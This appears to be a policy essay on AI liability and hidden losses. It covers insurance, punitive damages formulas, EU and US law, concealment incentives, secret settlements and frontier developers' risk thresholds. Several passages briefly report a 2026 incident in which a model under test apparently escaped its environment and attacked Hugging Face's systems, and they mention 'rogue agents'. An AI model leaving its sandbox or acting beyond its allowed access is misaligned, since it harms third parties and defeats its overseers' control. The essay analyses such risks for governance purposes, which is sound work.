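Compulsory insurance would make companies pay, through their premiums, for risks beyond their own assets. The insurer needs to know the expected loss up to the required limit and how it changes with the customer's precautions. Without the second estimate, the requirement can weaken the customer's incentive to take precautions. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its staff, the utility saves nothing by training them better. Without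 the policy, it would have its own $200 million at stake.

A serious objection to compulsory insurance today is that insurers often can't see which AI models their customers use. Few insurers also offer more than $25–50 million of AI cover, so a law requiring $1 billion would in effect let insurers decide who may operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can also shut out companies with few assets, even if their activity is worthwhile. According to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil would scale the requirement with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would spare most small companies.

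For harm that no insurer could cover, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. Courts should therefore charge companies for that risk when a related but smaller accident happens. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for a plaintiff's share:

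S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is linked to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

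Suppose a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss, N, is $100 million. The model then causes $50 million of ordinary harm, including $5 million to one plaintiff, whose type of injury is as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average injury. Her share of N is $100 million × 5/50 = $10 million, on top of compensation for her injury.

That calculation follows Weil's suggestion of using the actual harm as C_T. But if the model had only a 10% chance of causing the $50 million in harm, the company pays the $100 million in one case out of ten, so its expected payment is $10 million. Setting C_T to the true expected harm of $5 million raises the plaintiff's share to $100 million and the expected payment to N. Even then, the total falls short if some victims never sue. The formula therefore needs a good estimate of ordinary hidden losses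 as well as catastrophic ones.

N is the weakest input. Weil would have evaluators test whether a model is capable of each route to a catastrophe and how likely it is to take it, then add up the results to get a lower bound. They could use only what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. If one qualified expert puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, N is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

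Weil also concedes, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe, which is why his formula gives weight to the link between them. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give warning through smaller accidents. Critics such as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem. A regulator has to know which precautions work, while a company that expects to pay for harm will look for them itself. This argument is good if N is roughly right, but much weaker if N could be wrong by a factor of 100.

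The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Operators aren't liable for losses beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about them. Trout and colleagues suggest similar institutions for frontier AI, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

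A capped pool needs the least information. Private insurers estimate losses in the first layer, and members need an estimate of the chance that a loss will exceed it. The scheme can run without an estimate of the far tail, but the public bears the losses above the cap, and measuring that subsidy requires a tail estimate. For the power law above, losses beyond $16 billion make up about 5% of expected harm with an index of 1.24 and 67% with an index of 0.74. Critics of the cap can point to Shavell's result that ceilings on damages lead to too little care and too much of the activity.

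Defenders reply that without a cap there might be no private cover, and that members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. A shared pool would be harder to fund in AI, because ten developers would each have to promise $1.6 billion to match the nuclear pool, which almost 100 reactors share. One disaster could also sharply lower the share prices of all ten just as their payments fell due.

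### European and American law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. A company that sells another firm's system under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The directive provides compensation only to individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage.

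| Loss | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No |
| An agent loses a customer's money | No |
| A hiring model discriminates | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the directive doesn't change that. These rules provide no compensation for pure financial loss, although other laws may.

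The directive should make companies more likely to be held liable for injuries. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Contracts can't limit what a company owes the injured person under the directive, so a $100 cap like the one Character.AI invoked would have no effect on such a claim.

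If the new rules raised p from 25% to 50%, the multiplier needed would fall from 4 to 2. But the directive provides compensation without a multiplier, so companies would still pay for only half the harm on average. They can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. Companies will probably raise this defence often for AI models whose failures surprise their own developers. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

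A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament debated its return in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want a new law, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act is enough, although parts of it are not yet in force. The disagreement matters for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test and which the product directive wouldn't compensate because Hugging Face is a company.

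The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. A policy that relies on lawsuits depends on p, and unsettled law makes p both low and hard to estimate.

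The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley summarised his position at a September 2026 hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

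States make most American accident law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the system. The California rule removes one defense, but a victim still has to find out that an AI system was involved.

### Lawsuits bring losses to light and give reasons to hide them

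American plaintiffs can demand internal documents in a stage called discovery, which reveals facts that no database would contain. In the Tesla case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that the company had said it couldn't find. The lawsuit by book authors helped reveal how Anthropic had obtained its pirated copies. Each case adds a cost to the record and may alert other victims.

Some lawsuits do not produce an estimate of losses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but Liu notes that the group is seeking an injunction and no damages. A victory would therefore provide little information about what the attack cost.

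The prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an incident causes $10 million of harm, all of it compensable. The company will certainly have to pay if it reports the incident, but there is only a 25% chance that somebody finds out if it doesn't.

| Expected payment, in millions of dollars | Company reports | Company conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal the harm | 10 | 2.5 |
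| Damages are four times the harm in every case | 40 | 10 |
| Damages are four times the harm only after concealment | 10 | 10 |

Concealment saves the company $7.5 million under ordinary damages and $30 million if the court applies the multiplier to everyone. A multiplier meant to correct for hidden losses would therefore quadruple companies' financial incentive to hide them. Applying it only after concealment removes that incentive, and a small discount for prompt reporting would make reporting cheaper than concealment. This fits the theory, since Shavell's example of someone who should pay punitive damages is a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, as opposed to one that causes harm in plain sight.

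The rule still depends on knowing how often concealment succeeds. If the chance of discovery were 10%, concealing would have an expected cost of $4 million, while reporting would cost $10 million. The court would also have to distinguish concealment from ignorance. Porcaro cites Reuters reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and that it disclosed further breaches after more press coverage. The initial delay looks like poor monitoring. A penalty for knowing concealment would not address that, and could discourage a company from monitoring closely, because it can't be accused of hiding what it doesn't know.

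### Safe harbours and secret settlements

A safe harbour protects a company that reports an incident, and its effects depend on what it protects the company from. Immunity from damages would produce many reports but would remove the reason to prevent the harm. Waiving only the extra penalty, as in the last row of the table, lets victims keep their claims. A third version keeps the report itself out of court but lets plaintiffs obtain the underlying logs and emails through discovery. This version seems best for near misses and minor incidents, where the information is worth more than any damages.

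Aviation has a working model for confidential incident reporting. Pilots can send reports to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply to crimes or accidents. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous database for AI, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, together with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

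Voluntary reports can't show how many incidents happened, because nobody knows who stayed silent. A legal duty to report is therefore more useful for severe incidents. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products in the EU have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The duty covers security, so it usually wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

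Secret settlements pose a different problem, because both sides can gain from them at the expense of other victims. Suppose ten families each have a $5 million claim and one of them sues. A public settlement would lead four more to sue, costing the company $25 million in total. The company can instead offer the first family $10 million for its silence and save $15 million. That family gets twice its loss, and the other nine get nothing. If the settlement amount later leaked, an analyst who used it as a measure of harm would overstate the first family's loss and miss the other families' $45 million.

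A ban on secrecy would take away the privacy that some families want, especially after a child's death. It would also weaken victims' bargaining position, and more cases might go to trial, which would delay payment. Florida's law is narrower. Since 1990 it has made agreements unenforceable if they conceal a public hazard, such as a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. A company could argue that the hazard no longer exists because it has since replaced the faulty model.

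Analysts can estimate losses without names. Since 1990, insurers and others who pay medical malpractice claims in the United States have had to report each payment for a practitioner, including confidential settlements, to a federal data bank. Researchers can use a version without names. Trout and colleagues give another medical precedent, the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled malpractice claims into safety advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. A similar register for AI would record the amount, the type of harm and the system involved. Analysts could then measure how much larger confidential settlements are than public ones instead of guessing the ratio.

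Some hospitals have used a well-known loophole to keep doctors out of the malpractice data bank, settling in the hospital's name and having the doctor dropped from the claim. An AI register could avoid this by tying each payment to the AI system, whichever company signs the settlement.

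## What hidden losses do to the risk thresholds of frontier AI developers

Developers have to judge the risk before releasing a new model, whereas courts assess damages after the harm. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets thresholds at which the risks from their most capable models require safeguards or a halt. Hidden losses affect some kinds of threshold much more than others.

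### Thresholds on capability, risk and harm

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown security holes in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can check this without estimating what the attacks would cost.

A risk threshold combines likelihood and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a certain amount of economic damage. To check compliance, a company has to estimate the likelihood and the damage.

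A threshold on realised harm applies once people have died or lost money, as in most incident-reporting duties. It relies on a record of the harm rather than a forecast. In the central column of the worked estimate, the recorded cost of a large incident doubles before the last claim closes, and third parties bear further losses equal to half of that doubled amount. An incident with a full cost of $1 billion would therefore first be recorded at about $330 million, and a regulator who waited for the recorded cost to reach $1 billion would miss it.

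### The severity levels in policies and laws

Two OpenAI documents set risk thresholds at very different amounts. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, relies heavily on published risk reports and includes rules for external review. According to Anthropic's log of updates, one of the policy's capability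 thresholds concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress, which measures speed rather than harm.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, lets companies choose the threshold amounts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies following the Code must set and justify clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk.

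| Document | Severity level | Damage counted | Probability stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" | Economic damage | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Property damage or losses, single incident | No |
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Damage in general | No |
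| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | No amount, only capability levels | – | No |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property, single incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion | Damages to "rights in money or property" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No amount, companies set their own | – | Optional |

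New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that moved it closer to California's law.

None of these documents gives a numerical likelihood, so each contains only half of a risk threshold. California's SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer that accepts a 1% annual chance of disaster and one that accepts 0.001% could both claim to comply. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used almost the same death toll as SB 53 in its 2001 guidance on industrial sites, but it also set a frequency. It treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

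A developer can also follow the required format without reaching any particular level of safety. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a safety policy template based mainly on the EU Code and SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's $1 billion. If losses follow a power law, events above the higher amount are about 50 times rarer than events above the lower one with a tail index of 0.74, and about 700 times rarer with an index of 1.24. OpenAI's economic threshold is also high relative to its threshold for deaths. At $13 million per statistical life, 2,000 deaths correspond to $26 billion, so a purely economic disaster has to be about eight times as large to count as severe. California's two thresholds are much closer, since 50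 deaths correspond to $650 million.

### Losses outside the definitions

SB 53 covers harm only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The harm must also come from a single incident and consist of deaths, serious injuries or property losses. Several of the largest losses in earlier sections would not meet these conditions, even if a frontier model had caused all of them.

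| Case | Size | Why it would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement | A copyright claim, with none of the listed causes |
| An outage like CrowdStrike's | $5.4 billion | Mostly lost business, with little damage to property |
| Robodebt | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | About 433,000 separate debts over several years |
| Deaths that families attribute to chatbots | Unknown | One person at a time |

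Robodebt's victims faced an average debt of about A$4,000, so no single case was close to catastrophic. If a faulty AI model caused similar losses, a court might treat them as one incident because they had one cause, but the law doesn't settle the question. It's also unclear how much purely financial loss counts as loss of property. Stolen money presumably does, since the law lists theft, but lost profits are harder to include. The wording New York first passed, which included "rights in money", would have covered more.

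OpenAI's framework can also miss delayed harm. To qualify for the closest tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up slowly and could still be stopped fails the last condition. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot companion, accumulate over months of use and don't show up in pre-release tests of single answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks.

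OpenAI says it sets a high threshold here so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves out much of the cost. In the worked estimate, $1.7 billion of the $2.7 billion total came from incidents that each cost well under $1 billion, so nearly two-thirds of the expected cost would come from incidents smaller than any amount in the table of policies and laws.

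### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, which define how much risk is acceptable, and use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, they recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about risk, but harder to evaluate reliably.

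Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It estimates that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model. The annual chance is then about 0.5%. If the model tripled each group's chance, the total would rise to about 1.5%, so the company can allow at most a tripling. It can test whether the model stays within that limit by having volunteers attempt a simulated attack with and without the model.

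This calculation depends on how many groups are trying, which the company can't easily find out because most failed attacks enter no public record. If there are 500, tripling their chances raises the annual figure from about 5% to 14%, and the company can allow an increase of only about a fifth.

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from experience would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than any aircraft type has flown. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation can still be wrong, as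 it was for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a fault in the flight-control software.

The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, there has been about one major meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is 2.5 times the benchmark rate, though most of the reactors were outside American jurisdiction.

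These comparisons have drawn criticism. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website that shares its main title with the 2024 paper, covers discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit and has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out how hard it would be to set similar thresholds for frontier AI. An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and copies of the same model share the same flaws, so multiplying small probabilities as aircraft engineers do would greatly underestimate the risk. AI failures can also be caused by attackers who look for weak points, unlike failures from metal fatigue.

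The uncertainty of the estimates is a strong reason not to use them to approve a release, because a company could choose the optimistic figure for each input and end up well below the limit, and it has a commercial reason to do so. It is a weaker reason not to use a risk limit to help choose a capability threshold, because any such threshold already implies a view about how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Writing down the 50 groups and the 0.01% at least lets an outsider dispute them.

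How precise a threshold needs to be also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, describes thresholds as signs that a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. An error that leads to another month of tests is less serious than one that stops a product.

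Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, but regulators have no agreed figure to adopt. A year after Schuett co-wrote the original proposal, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked which thresholds to use, on the premise that the appropriate ones were still unclear.

### Ten years without a billion-dollar event

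Since nobody can calculate the risk from components, it is tempting to rely on the record. Suppose a regulator looks back over ten years and finds no AI incident that meets California's definition. If such events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20) / 10 = 0.30 per year

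A decade with no recorded billion-dollar event is therefore compatible with such events happening about once every three years. If investigators would trace only half of them to AI, the recorded rate is λ/2 and the upper bound on the true rate λ doubles to 0.60 a year. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the product of the number of years and the share of events that investigators trace.

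| Share of events traced to AI | Upper bound per year | Chance of at least one event in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 26% |
| Half | 0.60 | 45% |
| One in ten | 3.0 | 95% |

A billion-dollar loss is hard to hide, but AI's role in it may go unnoticed. Investigators could attribute a payment network's failure to a software fault and never ask whether an AI model wrote the faulty code.

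The count of zero also depends on the definition. If the regulator included Anthropic's copyright settlement, the count would be one and the upper bound would be 0.47 with full tracing. If it also included the Cruise crash, under the broad accounting that includes GM's charges, the bound would rise to 0.63.

A clean record can't show compliance with a strict limit within any useful period. Showing that events happen less than once in 100 years takes 300 years without a recorded event, or 600 if investigators trace only half of all events. The British limit of once in 5,000 years would take 15,000 years. The nuclear industry partly overcomes this problem because it runs hundreds of reactors at once, which adds hundreds of reactor-years of evidence every year. Having a thousand companies use the same AI model doesn't add evidence in the same way, because their uses aren't independent trials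 of the model.

The ten years also aren't equally informative. If use doubles every year, the whole decade contains only as much use as two years at the latest level, so the bound at that level is 1.5 events a year, even with full tracing. However, ordinary incidents per unit of use seem to have fallen, which would make the early years more dangerous than their small volume of use suggests. Nobody knows whether the rate of catastrophes per unit of use has fallen too.

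An upper bound on the rate of events is a worst case, and a decade with no recorded events is some evidence that the rate is lower. Suppose someone initially considers rates of one event in 10 years and one in 100 years equally likely. After ten years with no recorded events, the probability of the lower rate is 71% if every event would be traced, and 61% if only half would be. Both are higher than the initial 50%, but hardly high enough to justify removing a safeguard.

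Mengesha and colleagues write that one of the main problems with incident counts is that missing data is treated as an absence of harm. They advise analysts not to estimate a harm when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is good practice for an analyst, but a developer has to release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies a view of the risk.

### New capabilities have no loss history

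Even a complete record of past losses would be of little use in assessing a model that can do something new. A risk meets OpenAI's "net new" condition only if existing tools, such as those available in 2021, couldn't produce the same outcome without frontier AI, so almost by definition it has no loss history. OpenAI acknowledges that such risks may require significant safeguards even though the harms have never happened.

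Suppose an attacker must complete ten steps for a cyberattack to succeed. The table shows how the chance of success changes as a model improves at each step, assuming the steps are independent.

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first model would cause almost no losses, so even an insurer with perfect records of its use would judge it very safe. The third model is less than twice as good at each step but about 600 times as likely to complete the attack. Tests of individual steps would have revealed the growing danger earlier than loss data, which would have shown it only after the attacks began.

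Trout and colleagues add that AI agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capabilities. Companies therefore give agents more valuable tasks before the agents have become correspondingly more reliable, so the cost of past mistakes is a poor guide to the cost of future ones. Past losses are still useful for estimating familiar harms, such as ordinary scams.

### Setting limits on a hidden distribution

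A risk threshold can avoid relying on an average by capping the chance of exceeding a given loss, for example at 1 in 1,000 per year for losses above $100 billion. Such a cap makes sense even if the mean loss is infinite, in which case a limit on the expected loss would rule out every model. But whether a model meets the cap still depends on how heavy the tail is. If an event above $1 billion happens once in 20 years, one above $100 billion happens about once in 6,000 years with a tail index of 1.24 and once in 600 years with 0.74. The same model passes in the first case and fails in the second. This tenfold difference is smaller than the gap between a modest mean loss and an infinite one, but it is still too large for a simple pass or fail.

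A safety margin places the threshold below the level the company considers dangerous. Its size should depend on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, and the next test and the necessary safeguards together take six months, that length will grow 2.8-fold, so the company should act when a model can handle tasks about a third as long as those it considers dangerous. The margin also has to cover errors in the test. After a result like GPT-5.5's two successes in ten simulated attacks, a company can't rule out that the model succeeds half the time.

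OpenAI uses a margin of this kind. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. The margin gave the company more than three weeks to tighten its controls. OpenAI made both decisions without a published estimate of what misuse of Astra would cost.

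The main practical advantage of capability tests without loss estimates is that they produce results within days and companies can't distort them by settling lawsuits in secret. But the tests don't establish how strong a company's safeguards have to be. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the company still has to judge how much risk remains and how much is acceptable. Test results also don't reflect who has access to a model, though the same capability is more dangerous in a model with a billion users than in one with a hundred vetted customers.

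Near misses can fill part of the gap, because they are more common than disasters. The expected number of disasters per year is

near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

The American nuclear regulator has applied this idea for decades by estimating how likely each serious malfunction was to end in core damage. If there are 20 near misses a year and each has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.2 a year. The count of near misses is fairly stable, with a standard error of about 22%. The 1% is a judgement, and if it could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, the expected number of disasters ranges from 0.02 to 1 a year.

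The attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI test was a near miss in this sense. It killed nobody and, as far as is known, cost far less than $1 billion, so it would not have met a realised-harm threshold set at California's level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless changed its safety practices and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still used the High and Critical categories.

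But a trigger should depend on how serious a single event was, for example whether a model got out of its test environment and reached another company's systems, and not on the number of near misses. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and will probably find more near misses even if its models behave no worse, so a company that monitored less would seem safer.

Capability thresholds with a safety margin seem the best basis for decisions today, since they depend least on hidden losses. Exceedance limits are more useful for checking whether those thresholds are consistent with each other. A developer that allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss from biology but a 1 in 100 chance of the same loss from cyberattacks ought to explain why. Developers can then use near misses to find out which assumptions were wrong before a disaster happens.

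### What caution costs

Developers who add wide safety margins to uncertain estimates will sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the delay and expense that precautions can cause. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI says securing its research environments caused great expense and delay, but it gave no dollar amount, so the cost of preventing incidents is also partly hidden.

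Koessler and colleagues discuss this trade-off between false alarms and misses. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 19 dangerous and 98 safe ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. The test would still be worthwhile if its alarms prevented more losses than they caused.

| For 1,000 models, in billions of dollars | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented |
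|---|---|---|
| Each alarm costs $5 billion, every dangerous model causes a $100 billion disaster | 490 | 1,900 |
| Same, but only one dangerous model in ten causes a disaster | 490 | 190 |
| Same as the second row, but each alarm costs $0.5 billion | 49 | 190 |

In the second row, the developer would do better to ignore the test, even though the disasters are real and the test is fairly accurate. The third row shows that a cheap first response, such as extra testing or release to a small group of customers, can be worth it on evidence that would not justify a halt.

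Hidden losses strengthen the case for caution. If each disaster's full cost is $300 billion because third parties bear two-thirds of it, the harm prevented in the second row rises to $570 billion and the halt becomes worthwhile. But the benefits of AI are also underreported. No database records the pedestrian a driverless car avoided hitting, or the security hole a company closed because a model found it first. If each delay really costs $15 billion in lost benefits, the false alarms cost $1,470 billion and the halt is again a mistake. An analyst who corrects only the losses for under-reporting will therefore recommend too much caution.

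Competition reduces what a pause can achieve. If a rival will release a similar model in three months, a developer that waits six months prevents at most the harm from the first three, unless it uses the time to build defences that also work against the rival's model. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI's framework has a section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. The argument that a rival's release limits the benefit of waiting is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it to justify not waiting. A threshold set by law avoids this problem because it applies to the rival too. This is a reason to state a probability in the law as well as in company policies.
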